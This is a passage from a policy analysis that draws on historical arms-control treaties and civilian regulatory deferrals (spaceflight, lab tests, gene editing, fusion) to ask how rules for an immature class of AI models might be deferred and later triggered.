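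The London treaty finally capped large cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits. The countries also agreed not to lay down replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to the treaty text reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

Navies needed cruisers anyway, so the treaty didn't cause all of this construction, but it did encourage every navy to build the largest type allowed. Similarly, if a compute cap applied to each training run but not to the number of runs, a company might train many models just under the cap and connect them into one system.

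### "Other physical principles"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if one could block an attack, the other would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each country two defended areas, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each.

In 1972, a missile defence consisted of radars, launchers and interceptor missiles. The negotiators knew that lasers or particle beams might one day do the same job, and they dealt with this possibility in two places. One was Article V, which banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. According to an official account reproduced by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace-studies site, the ban was meant to ease the pressure of technological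 change.

The negotiators also added Agreed Statement D. According to the text given by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), if defences "based on other physical principles" appeared and could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and then to agreement through the amendment procedure. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the talks would take place in the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent joint body for questions about the treaty.

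Nobody needed the statement for more than a decade. Then, in March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence research programme, soon named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which included work on lasers in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such systems. Until then, American officials had publicly treated tests in space as forbidden.

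The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, printed that month, sets the disputed passages side by side. Article V bans all space-based defences and mentions no exception for new technology, while Statement D leaves limits on new technology for the two countries to discuss later.

### The two readings

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the new, broad reading. Article II of the treaty describes a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. He argued that the rest of the treaty, including Article V, therefore applied only to those three kinds of equipment. He added that Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered lasers. He also thought the secret negotiating record showed the Soviets resisting a ban on future systems.

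Supporters of the older, narrow reading pointed out that Article II first defines a missile defence by its function, as a system to counter long-range missiles in flight. The word "currently" suggests that the list of equipment describes the technology of 1972 and was never meant to be complete. On this reading, Article V allows development and testing only at fixed sites on land. Statement D still has a use, because it prevents a country from deploying a new kind of defence at those sites before the two sides have agreed on limits.

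The readings differed less than the argument over them suggests:

| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research on lasers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a laser defence at a fixed site on land | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed |
| Testing a laser defence in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser defence | Banned unless the countries amend the treaty | Banned unless the countries agree on limits |

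Tests in space mattered a great deal, however, because engineers could not show that a space-based laser worked without them.

The narrow reading has more support in the text and the history. Gerard Smith and nearly all the senior members of his negotiating team backed it. Smith had also told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development did not cover laboratory work and applied only once engineers began field-testing a prototype, where the other country could see it.

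Even so, the drafters had left room for the dispute, because Statement D requires the two countries to talk but doesn't plainly say what they may do in the meantime. An explicit ban on testing new systems outside fixed land sites until the countries had agreed on limits would have settled the matter. Deferral clauses in an AI treaty could fail the same way if they provided for discussion but set no rule for the waiting period.

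### The Senate's response and the treaty's end

Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz tried to calm the dispute by announcing that the government considered the broad reading legally correct but would keep SDI within the narrow one. Adherence to the narrow reading was therefore a policy that any president could change.

Senator Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, studied the classified record and gave three speeches on it in March 1987. He concluded that the Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 on the narrow reading and that the record did not justify a different one. From the end of 1987, Congress used defence spending laws to bar the government from paying for tests that would violate the narrow reading. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that a president must follow the interpretation shared with the Senate at the time of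 approval.

President Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had renamed SDI and dropped most of its goals. In March 1997, Clinton and Russian President Boris Yeltsin agreed on the elements of a further deal about defences against shorter-range missiles. Their joint statement, in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), bars both countries from developing, testing or deploying space-based interceptors for such defences, or substitutes based on other physical principles. It describes the technology as still in its early stages. The resulting agreements never took effect.

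President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to deploy improved radar-guided interceptor missiles at fixed sites on land, the technology that the negotiators of 1972 had known best. The treaty allowed fewer of these missiles than he wanted, and not in the places he wanted them. The clause for future technology had caused years of argument, but in the treaty's 30 years neither country deployed a laser that could stop long-range missiles.

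The negotiators had a better method for equipment with more than one use. According to a US Department of State analysis, the treaty allowed air-defence and space-tracking systems but forbade either country to test or convert them for use against long-range missiles. An official could judge a radar by how its owner used it. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be a rule that applies to a particular use, such as running a world model as part of a weapon.

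### A five-year ban on bombing from balloons

Russia proposed the balloon ban at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, along with limits on armies, navies, guns and explosives. Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), a history of attempts to regulate bombing, describes the ban as one of the few Russian proposals to succeed. The great powers rejected nearly every limit on weapons they already relied on.

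Balloons were easy to give up because they drifted with the wind and the few attempts to bomb from them had failed. In 1849 Austrian forces released small balloons carrying bombs towards Venice, and the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. A later law-journal article, *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, lists the undeveloped state of aviation among the reasons governments gave for accepting the ban.

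The same conference refused to ban weapons that were new but looked promising. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900), by Holls, a member of the American delegation, records a vote on automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted. Nine states favoured a ban, six opposed it and six abstained. Russia was the only great power in favour. The Russians also wanted to forbid all new weapons based on electricity or chemistry, but the delegates set this aside after a brief discussion.

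If the great naval powers had a chance to stop submarines, it was at the 1899 conference. Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan, which had large fleets to protect, would have accepted a ban if every other country did. Smaller navies refused because they saw submarines as a cheap defence. By 1907 submarines had become effective and most large navies were building them, so nobody proposed a ban. When Britain tried again at Washington in 1921, every other delegation opposed it.

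### Crozier's argument for a time limit

A sub-committee first approved a permanent ban on bombing from balloons. Captain William Crozier, an American military delegate, objected that the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever". He asked for a five-year ban instead.

Part of his case was humanitarian. A drifting balloon would hit people at random, often without helping the side that used it. A steerable airship might drop its bombs accurately, which would remove the main objection to bombing. Holls adds that the time limit "preserves liberty of action" if inventors make progress.

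The United States also had aircraft research to protect. The US Army had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aeroplane that could carry a person, and Royse thinks such experiments probably influenced Crozier's proposal. Russia's airship projects had failed while those of other countries advanced, which gave Russia a reason to want a permanent ban. The Russian delegate asked for a ban of at least ten years but accepted five so that the vote would be unanimous.

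The delegates worded the ban broadly. The text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross prohibits attacks from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", which would have included aeroplanes. A German delegate had insisted on "new" so that the ban could not affect existing weapons such as artillery. But the declaration applied only in wars between countries that had all accepted it, and it stopped binding them if a country that had not accepted it joined the fighting.

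### The 1907 renewal and the first air raids

The ban took effect on 4 September 1900 and expired exactly five years later. Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, an entry in the Dutch treaty register, shows that China ratified it in November 1904 and so was bound by it for less than ten months. Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin had flown his first airship in July 1900, and the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane in December 1903. No government arranged to renew the ban before it expired.

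Belgium proposed renewing the ban at the second Hague conference in 1907. According to *The Peace Convention*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that August on Papers Past, 30 countries supported the proposal in committee, though Germany would agree only if everyone did. The five that voted against it included France and Russia, although Russia had proposed the original ban eight years earlier.

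The new declaration was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force. FCDO's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) records Britain's ratification in November 1909. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, the United States was the only other great power to ratify it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not, so the countries most likely to use aircraft against one another were never bound by it.

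An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in November 1911, over Libya. Even a ten-year ban would have expired 14 months earlier. German airships bombed Liège, Belgium, in the first days of the First World War, and German air raids on Britain had killed about 1,400 people by the end of the war. The 1907 declaration did not apply because so many of the countries at war had not accepted it.

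Crozier's time limit let governments reconsider the ban when they knew more, as he had wanted. By then they knew that aircraft would be useful, and most of the great powers declined to renew it. A permanent ban would have been harder to abandon quietly, but the clause about non-members would still have ended it in a large war. Supporters of a time limit on AI rules should expect governments to decline renewal again if a class of models becomes valuable before it becomes alarming.

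The 1907 conference did produce one rule on bombing that proved more durable. Delegates who had wanted a permanent ban on attacks from the air instead got the words "by whatever means" added to an existing article that forbade armies to attack undefended towns. Armies broke this rule many times, but new inventions never made it obsolete, because it protected a kind of target and didn't depend on how aircraft were described.

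### Blinding lasers

Governments banned blinding laser weapons in October 1995, in the fourth protocol to a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. These weapons existed by then, but no army had used them widely. A Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the United States canceled a portable system at about the same time.

The protocol forbids the use or transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or damage an enemy's cameras. Blinding someone by accident with such a laser does not break the ban, but armies must take all feasible precautions to avoid this.

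As with balloons, most countries gave up little, because blinding soldiers offered few military advantages that other weapons lacked. They also had a strong moral objection. Armies have not adopted blinding lasers since, which makes the protocol one of the better examples of an early ban. Its scope is narrow, though. It would not cover a device that blinded people with an intense flash from something other than a laser, or a powerful laser designed for use against cameras.

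### Definition by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 cover weapons that nobody has invented yet, because they define weapons mainly by purpose. The biological convention covers any germ or toxin, whatever its origin, of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The chemical convention covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research on protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

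Water companies use chlorine to kill bacteria, and the convention doesn't put it on its lists of specially controlled chemicals. But chlorine became a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped cylinders of it on towns. The convention also covers novel nerve agents. The agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 was not yet on the lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. The convention would also forbid making one of MegaSyn's new molecules in order to poison people.

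It is easier to ban work by its purpose than to verify that purpose through inspection. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do medical research. The chemical convention uses a broad definition to determine what is illegal, but it also has inspectors, and its lists are used to decide which factories they should visit regularly.

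### Why purpose is harder to apply to AI

A definition by purpose could work for some specialised models. A treaty might ban training a model in order to design biological weapons. The ban would cover a new kind of protein model from the first day, without specifying a FLOP figure or a list of methods.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose for an inspector to discover, so a company could truthfully declare a peaceful purpose and still produce a dangerous model. For example, it may train a chatbot to write software, teach mathematics and answer questions about medicine. The same skills help the chatbot find weaknesses in other people's software, whether for security teams that need to know about them or for criminals who want to exploit them.

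The amount of compute in a training run also reveals less about its purpose than the size of a chemical stockpile does. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country hold no more than a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes, because research on protection needs only small amounts. Hundreds of tonnes of nerve agent would be strong evidence of a weapons programme. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP isn't strong evidence of a harmful purpose, because a company could use that much compute to train either a tutor or a hacking tool.

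A model's purpose can also change after an inspection, because a customer can turn a harmless model to a harmful use with new instructions or a little post-training. Inspectors can look for the factories, stockpiles and means of delivery that chemical weapons need, but a copied model file needs none of these.

Many supporters of a cap worry most about systems that cause unintended harm. A rule based on the developer's purpose would miss this danger, because a well-meaning company could build such a system by mistake. A ban based on capability, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would cover accidents as well as misuse, but it depends on tests that don't yet exist for immature model types.

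Purpose can be hard to judge even for a specialised model. A laboratory designing vaccines might train one on the viral genomes that Evo 2's developers left out, and someone planning a weapon might train another on the same data in the same way. An inspector might find no difference between the two finished models.

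## What happened when regulators waited?

Regulators of civilian technologies also have to decide how to treat a field before it has much of a safety record. Their task is easier than a treaty negotiator's in one respect, because a legislature can change its own rules without a rival government's consent. The four cases below show different approaches. The US Congress temporarily banned most safety rules for private spaceflight, and the US medical regulator chose not to enforce its rules for laboratory tests. The European Union applied its strictest rules to gene-edited plants by default. American nuclear regulators first postponed rules for fusion energy, then adopted lighter ones than they use for existing reactors.

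### Commercial human spaceflight

The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 gave the US government authority over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft during launch and re-entry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exercises this authority. But the same act barred the FAA from proposing most occupant-safety rules for eight years, a ban usually called the "learning period".

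SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period* explains that legislators expected passenger flights to begin soon and didn't want to burden a new business. So they planned to wait until enough flights had taken place to show which rules the industry needed. In the meantime, companies must warn passengers of the risks in writing, including that the government hasn't certified the spacecraft. The FAA can still make rules to protect people on the ground, and it sets basic medical and training requirements.

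Passenger flights took much longer to arrive. In 2012, when the ban was due to end, no US company had carried a paying passenger on its own spacecraft. Congress has moved the date at least six times:

| When Congress acted | Type of law | New end of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Commercial space law | October 2012 |
| 2012 | Aviation law | October 2015 |
| 2015 | Commercial space law | October 2023 |
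| September 2023 | Temporary spending law | January 2024 |
| Winter 2023–24 | Short-term aviation laws | May 2024 |
| May 2024 | Aviation law | January 2025 |
| December 2024 | Defence law | January 2028 |

If the ban ends as currently scheduled, it will have lasted 23 years, nearly three times as long as Congress first intended. The later extensions took little effort because legislators attached them to bills they were likely to pass anyway. The May 2024 extension was one section of a 1,083-page aviation bill. The December extension was in a 1,813-page defence bill, according to SpaceNews.

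### The exception for accidents

The ban has an exception. The FAA may propose a rule about a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board. It may also propose one after an unplanned event that put people on board at high risk, even if nobody was hurt.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), only one event had met these conditions by May 2025. In October 2014, SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane built for the tourism company Virgin Galactic, broke up during a test flight. One pilot died and the other was badly injured. Investigators found that the co-pilot had unlocked the plane's movable tail too early, and that the builder had not designed safeguards against such a mistake.

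The FAA could then have proposed a rule but didn't, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which led the investigation, did not recommend new regulations. This may have been reasonable, because the accident happened on a test flight without passengers and the company could fix the fault itself. But the case shows that such an exception permits a regulator to act without requiring it to. A deferral for an immature AI class could include the same exception, with the same weakness. The exception would also be of little use if the first serious accident were irreversible.

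### The argument over ending the ban

In 2023 the FAA told Congress that both it and the industry were ready for the ban to end. The agency planned to start with broad performance requirements, so that companies with different spacecraft could meet them in different ways. An independent assessment by RAND, a research organisation, also recommended letting the ban expire and giving the FAA more resources.

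The companies disagreed. All the US operators of crewed commercial spacecraft sat on an FAA advisory committee, and they unanimously called the learning period crucial to a safe industry. A senior SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and slow safer designs. Another SpaceX official said that launch licensing already overwhelmed the FAA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA's space office had regularly employed fewer staff than its budget allowed.

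Some companies also worried that regulation would make them reveal trade secrets, but RAND found no quantifiable evidence for this concern. The advisory committee wanted to wait until flights were routine and frequent, which it admitted "could take decades".

The flight record suggests that the committee was right about how much time was needed. By May 2025, companies had flown 51 crewed missions under FAA licences or permits, 36 of them suborbital flights, which reach space but don't circle the Earth. One of the suborbital flights had a fatal accident, a rate of 2.8 per cent, but with so few flights the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 14.5 per cent.

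NASA requires the designers of spacecraft that carry its astronauts to show an estimated risk of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270. Suppose that a company wanted to demonstrate this from its flight record alone. It would need n flights without a fatal accident, where

(1 − 1/270)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 807.

The whole American industry had flown fewer than a tenth of that number in two decades, using several different designs. NASA therefore relies on engineers' estimates of how each part might fail. Regulators of an immature class of AI models may also need other evidence, because the models could spread before anyone can collect a convincing record of safe operation.

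The ban doesn't seem to have produced much other knowledge. Its supporters hoped that companies would share safety data and agree on voluntary standards. The FAA reported in 2023 that this work was less advanced than it had expected, and suggested that the lack of regulation might be partly why. RAND did not find that the ban had helped. In 2015 Congress ordered a series of reports on the industry's readiness, but the December 2024 extension required no new ones.

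The end of the ban won't bring immediate rules either. The FAA estimated that a final rule would take about five years from April 2023, when it set up an advisory committee. The ban stops it from proposing a rule before 2028, so a final rule will probably come some years after that. Congress may also extend the ban again. One House bill would have kept it until October 2031, and a Senate bill would have added five years.

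### Laboratory-developed medical tests

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA’s Attempt to Regulate Lab-Developed Tests Struck Down in Federal Court*. A doctor sends in a blood or tissue sample, and the laboratory sends back a result. The laboratory generally doesn't sell the test itself to other laboratories or patients.

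In 1976 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over medical devices, including the test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories. The FDA later said that laboratories' own tests were devices too, but it generally didn't enforce its requirements against them, a policy it called "enforcement discretion". Unlike the ban on spaceflight rules, this policy had no end date.

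Most laboratory-developed tests were fairly simple in 1976, and hospitals often ran them for their own patients. By 2024 they included complex genetic tests that companies ran on samples from all over the country. The FDA estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered roughly 80,000 laboratory-developed tests.

The FDA tried more than once to end the policy. It published draft plans in 2014 and dropped them after the 2016 election. A bill to create a new system for these tests failed in Congress in 2022. By then there was evidence on both sides. The start-up Theranos had sold unreliable blood tests as laboratory-developed tests, and in 2016 it voided two years of results from its own machines. Laboratories had a strong example in the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when emergency rules delayed testing by requiring them to get the FDA's permission before using their own tests.

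In May 2024 the FDA published a final rule that would have phased out enforcement discretion in five stages over four years. The first stage was about to begin when Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the whole rule on 31 March 2025, according to McCarter & English's *Texas District Court Vacates FDA’s Final Rule Expanding Oversight to Laboratory Tests* (2025).

### Did the long wait decide the case?

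The judge decided the case on the meaning of the statute. ASCP's *Federal Judge Vacates FDA’s LDT Rule* (2025) reports that he held a "device" to be unambiguously a tangible, manufactured product. A laboratory-developed test is a professional service, in which trained staff use equipment and chemicals to answer a doctor's question. The machines may be devices, but that doesn't make the whole procedure one. Congress had also passed separate laws on laboratory quality, which another agency enforces.

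The FDA had argued that a test can harm a patient in the same way whether a manufacturer or a laboratory designed it. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate both, but it didn't persuade the judge that Congress had already done so.

If he was right, the FDA never had this power, and a rule issued in 1977 would have been just as unlawful. On that view, the problem stayed hidden for almost half a century because the FDA didn't enforce the requirement, which left laboratories little reason to challenge it.

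The delay probably still made the FDA's position worse. From 1984 to 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than two months after the FDA issued its rule. Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) notes that the Texas judge relied on that decision. Since he thought the statute was clear, he might have ruled against the FDA under the old approach too. But a different judge in the 1990s could have found "device" ambiguous and accepted the agency's reading.

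*Loper Bright* also allows judges to give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and applied consistently. The FDA had no such record for laboratory-developed tests. The wait gave its opponents time to grow in number and organise well. Large laboratory companies and professional bodies brought the lawsuits, and ASCP, a society for pathologists and laboratory staff, filed a brief supporting them.

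The US government chose not to appeal (Levenson, 2025), so no higher court has examined the judge's reasoning. Congress could settle the matter by explicitly giving the FDA the power. If legislators delay covering a class of AI models, they could avoid a similar lawsuit by stating in the original law that the regulator may cover it later.

### Gene-edited plants in the European Union

The EU took nearly the opposite approach to genetically modified organisms (GMOs), using default coverage with a carve-out. Its 2001 directive requires a risk assessment and official approval before anyone releases a GMO into the environment or puts it on the market. The directive defines GMOs broadly, so it generally covers new techniques that alter an organism's genes unless it specifically exempts them.

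The directive exempted mutagenesis. For decades, plant breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then grown the seeds and kept any useful plants. European farmers already grew many crops bred this way.

In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a tool that can change a plant's genes at a chosen point. Seed companies argued that this kind of editing was a form of mutagenesis and should be exempt from the EU's GMO rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in July 2018. It held that the exemption covered only methods with a long record of safe use, and that the risks of newer methods might prove similar to those of inserting foreign genes. Gene-edited plants therefore came under the full rules.

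Many plant scientists found this illogical, because radiation can cause thousands of unplanned mutations while a gene editor may change only a few letters of DNA. The court's decision was a reasonable reading of the directive, whose drafters had exempted older methods because people had experience with them. But a rule based on experience favours old methods even when a new one is more precise. The whitelist of training methods in the draft AI treaty could have the same effect.

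### Eight years to a lighter law

EU governments asked the European Commission to study the problem in 2019, and the Commission concluded in 2021 that the old rules no longer suited the new techniques. It proposed a separate law in July 2023. The European Parliament and the national governments argued for more than two years, particularly about patents and labels, before reaching a provisional deal in December 2025.

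Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026) describes the main change, which is that the law looks at the genetic characteristics of the finished plant instead of the method used to make it. It creates two categories:

- NGT-1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them largely like ordinary plants.
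- NGT-2 plants include the remaining, more heavily changed plants. They stay under stricter rules, and each country may restrict or ban their cultivation.

Organic farmers may not use either kind, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

On 17 June 2026 the Parliament approved the governments' version without amendments. According to a note from the Council of the European Union (2026), the law counted as adopted from that point, with only signatures and publication remaining. It will apply two years after it enters into force, so the old rules will have covered gene-edited plants for about ten years after the court's decision.

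Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association, welcomed the law in *EU finally adopts NGT Regulation* (2026) but called the process exceptionally long and complex. Critics think the law goes too far. Inf'OGM (2026), a French group that monitors GMOs, argues that it will in practice deregulate the vast majority of planned gene-edited plants, even though they still fit the legal definition of a GMO.

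This case weakens an assumption often made in favour of early coverage, that a government can easily lift a limit once a technology proves harmless. Passing a new law took eight years, even though farmers and companies strongly supported the change and no single country could block it. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States or China could block such a change alone.

Europe's losses in those years are hard to measure, because nobody can count the crops that companies decided not to develop. Meanwhile, Europeans could learn from other countries such as Japan, where a company began selling a gene-edited tomato in 2021. The strict default also kept the decision open, since the EU would have had few plants to recall if a danger had appeared. A country that restricted a class of AI models could similarly learn from others, but it wouldn't be safe from a dangerous model built elsewhere.

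### Fusion energy in the United States

Existing nuclear power plants use fission, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms. No fusion machine yet produces electricity for sale, although 29 American companies were trying to build one in mid-2025.

In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) claimed jurisdiction over commercial fusion machines that could affect public safety or national security. It told its staff to wait until commercial use became more predictable before putting much effort into rules. The NRC set no end date for the deferral, but by claiming jurisdiction it avoided the uncertainty that the FDA later faced.

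Congress brought the wait to an end. A law of 2019 required the NRC to have a framework for advanced reactors, including fusion, by the end of 2027. In January 2023 the agency's staff presented three choices, which Clean Air Task Force's *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026) describes:

- Regulate fusion machines like fission reactors.
- Use the rules for "byproduct material", which cover radioactive substances in hospitals, factories and particle accelerators.
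- Use a hybrid system, in which the hazards of each design determine which of those two sets of rules it must follow.

The staff recommended the hybrid. In April 2023 the commissioners chose the byproduct rules, and Congress wrote that choice into law the following year.

### Why fusion got lighter rules

The choice rested mostly on physics. *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), the NRC's proposed rule, lists several features shared by all the designs now under development. They contain no uranium or plutonium that could sustain a chain reaction. Fusion needs active equipment to continue, so it stops if something fails. The machine's structure stays warm afterwards, but not enough to need emergency cooling. The worst credible accidents should give a person outside the site less than 1 rem of radiation, a fifth of what the United States allows a nuclear worker in a year.

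Fusion still produces intense radiation while the machine runs and gradually makes its parts radioactive. Many designs also use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can escape through metal. The byproduct rules base their requirements on the amount of radioactive material on site. If a machine has more than 20,000 curies of loose tritium, or about 2 grams, its owner must either show that an accident would expose nobody off site to more than 1 rem or prepare an emergency plan.

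Companies have told the NRC to expect 5 to 10 million curies at a commercial plant, 250 to 500 times that threshold. NS Energy's *Setting the Rules for Next-Decade Fusion Power* reports an expected inventory of less than 100 grams, or about 1 million curies. Both figures would trigger the requirement, so the rule works even though nobody yet knows what a typical plant will contain.

The commissioners limited their decision to known designs. If a future design has hazards well beyond those of current ones, the staff must notify the commissioners and recommend a response. The proposed rule gives examples of the designs and fuels it covers and excludes speculative ones that work very differently. Regulators can also add conditions to individual licences.

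This approach is less automatic than the hybrid the staff preferred, because someone has to notice that a new design is unusually dangerous, but it gave developers more certainty. It also has supporters outside the industry. *The Fusion Framework*, from the environmental research group the Breakthrough Institute, calls the byproduct route the most sensible near-term solution.

### Where the fusion rule stands

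The NRC published its proposed rule on 26 February 2026 and took comments until 27 May. In a March report to Congress, the NRC (2026) promised a final version by December 2027. According to NS Energy, the agency had earlier planned to propose the rule in May 2025 and finalize it in October 2026. It is now more than a year behind that plan but still within Congress's deadline. The agency expects the first commercial fusion machine to start operating as early as 2028, so even a short further delay could mean that the machine starts before the rule is final.

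Some states have gone ahead. Forty states have agreements that let them license byproduct material themselves, and Tennessee brought in the country's first dedicated fusion rules on 9 June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). On 31 August the state licensed Type One Energy to start a project near Oak Ridge. Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) reports that the company will first build a prototype, then a 400-megawatt power plant that it hopes to have fully running by 2034.

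Type One has a Tennessee licence, but the general federal byproduct rules already apply to it. The first projects may still influence the final rule, because a regulator may hesitate to adopt requirements that a half-built plant can't meet. The NRC plans to update its guidance within a year of the first commercial machine starting up, using what inspectors have learned from that machine.

### Comparing the four cases

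| Case | Treatment while immature | Planned end | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight | Almost no occupant-safety rules | October 2012 | Congress has extended the ban to January 2028 |
| Laboratory-developed tests | FDA didn't enforce its rules | None | A court struck down the attempt to start enforcement |
| Gene-edited plants in the EU | Full GMO rules after the 2018 decision | None | Legislators adopted a lighter law, which applies from 2028 |
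| Fusion energy | No dedicated federal rules | None until Congress set a deadline of 2027 | The NRC has proposed a rule and is due to finish it by December 2027 |

Only the spaceflight deferral had an end date from the start, and it didn't end on time. The FDA failed to end its forbearance after almost 50 years. The fusion deferral ended early enough for regulators to choose a set of rules before any commercial plant existed. The European case involved no deferral, but the strict default lasted long after many scientists and the Commission had concluded that it didn't suit gene editing.

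These four cases are too few to give a success rate, and they appear here because they show different approaches and attracted a lot of attention. A regulator that reviewed a minor exemption on schedule and ended it would leave much less of a public record. The cases therefore show some of the ways a review can fail, but they can't be used to estimate s, the chance of a failed review in the decision model described earlier.

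Companies that benefited from a wait were its main defenders. Spaceflight operators asked Congress for more time even though the FAA, which would have written the rules, said it was ready. Laboratories didn't need to ask for more time, because the FDA's policy continued until the agency changed it, so they could concentrate on opposing each attempt to change it. But fusion companies wanted federal rules, as long as the rules were light, because investors and local officials were unlikely to support a power plant without a clear way to license it. Developers of an immature AI class might also accept early rules if the alternative were the strict cap that applies to language models.

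The trouble over laboratory tests fits Collingridge's dilemma, since the tests became harder to control as more hospitals and companies relied on them. Spaceflight fits less well, because the industry won another three-year delay in regulation in 2024, when it was still small and only three American companies could launch people into space.

The cases also differ in how much the authorities learned while they waited. Twenty years of spaceflight produced too few flights to measure the risk, and companies made slow progress on shared standards. The NRC could reach useful conclusions about fusion without any commercial plants, because physicists understand why the reaction stops and can calculate how much radiation might escape. Regulators have no comparable theory for working out the most harm that a world model or a robot-control model could do.

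## How can a deferral be made to end when the class matures?

Congress set a deadline for the fusion deferral, but nothing required the FDA's policy on laboratory tests to end. A drafter who defers coverage of an AI model class can settle in advance what officials will watch, who will decide that the class has matured, and what will happen if the deciders can't agree.

### What officials could watch

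Bommasani and colleagues judge a threshold by how early its figure becomes known, how easily people can agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. The same tests suit a trigger for ending a deferral. Outside checking matters a great deal, because an earlier AI rule in New York left companies to decide whether it applied to them, and few visibly complied.

The compute spent on a class's largest run is the easiest trigger to observe, because officials can check it before and after training. If the largest run in a class used 10²² FLOP and grew fourfold a year, the recent pace for notable models, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3.3 years. That would give officials time to prepare, although a rich company could make the same jump in one run. The trigger would fire too late for a class that is dangerous at low compute, such as drug-design tools like MegaSyn. As chips got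 cheaper, more harmless models would cross a fixed threshold, so the trigger would also fire too often. Heim and Koessler would use compute at most as a first filter, as would Bommasani and colleagues.

The measured trend in a class's ability as training compute increases comes closer to what "mature" means. Suppose a developer trains models of the new class with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, and they get 40, 33 and 27 per cent of the answers wrong on a shared test. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by about 0.82. If the best chatbot under the cap gets 20 per cent wrong, the new class should match it at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Officials could act on that forecast before anyone trained a model with that much compute.

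The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the factor is 0.86 instead of 0.82, the crossing point moves to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Three lucky results could set off a false alarm, while a sudden jump in ability, like GPT-3's in arithmetic, might not show up in the smaller models. Developers also own the results and may prefer to keep them private, so the law would have to require developers to submit them.

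Matching covered models on the same tests is a more direct sign that a class could replace them. AI Futures Project would include some private tests when measuring ability, so that developers can't prepare their models for them, and would let outside evaluators test models that companies use only internally. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes adjusting the compute threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. An AI law could use the same event to end a deferral. Because tests are imprecise, the paper recommends a broad set of them and a substantial safety margin. With a margin of a fifth, the deferral would end once the class scored 80 points on tests where covered models scored 100.

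A parity trigger can't fire until someone has trained a model that meets it, and it may never fire if the tests don't suit the class. It could also fire too easily if parity on one test were enough, since a chess program beats every chatbot at chess. A drafter should therefore require parity on most of the tests.

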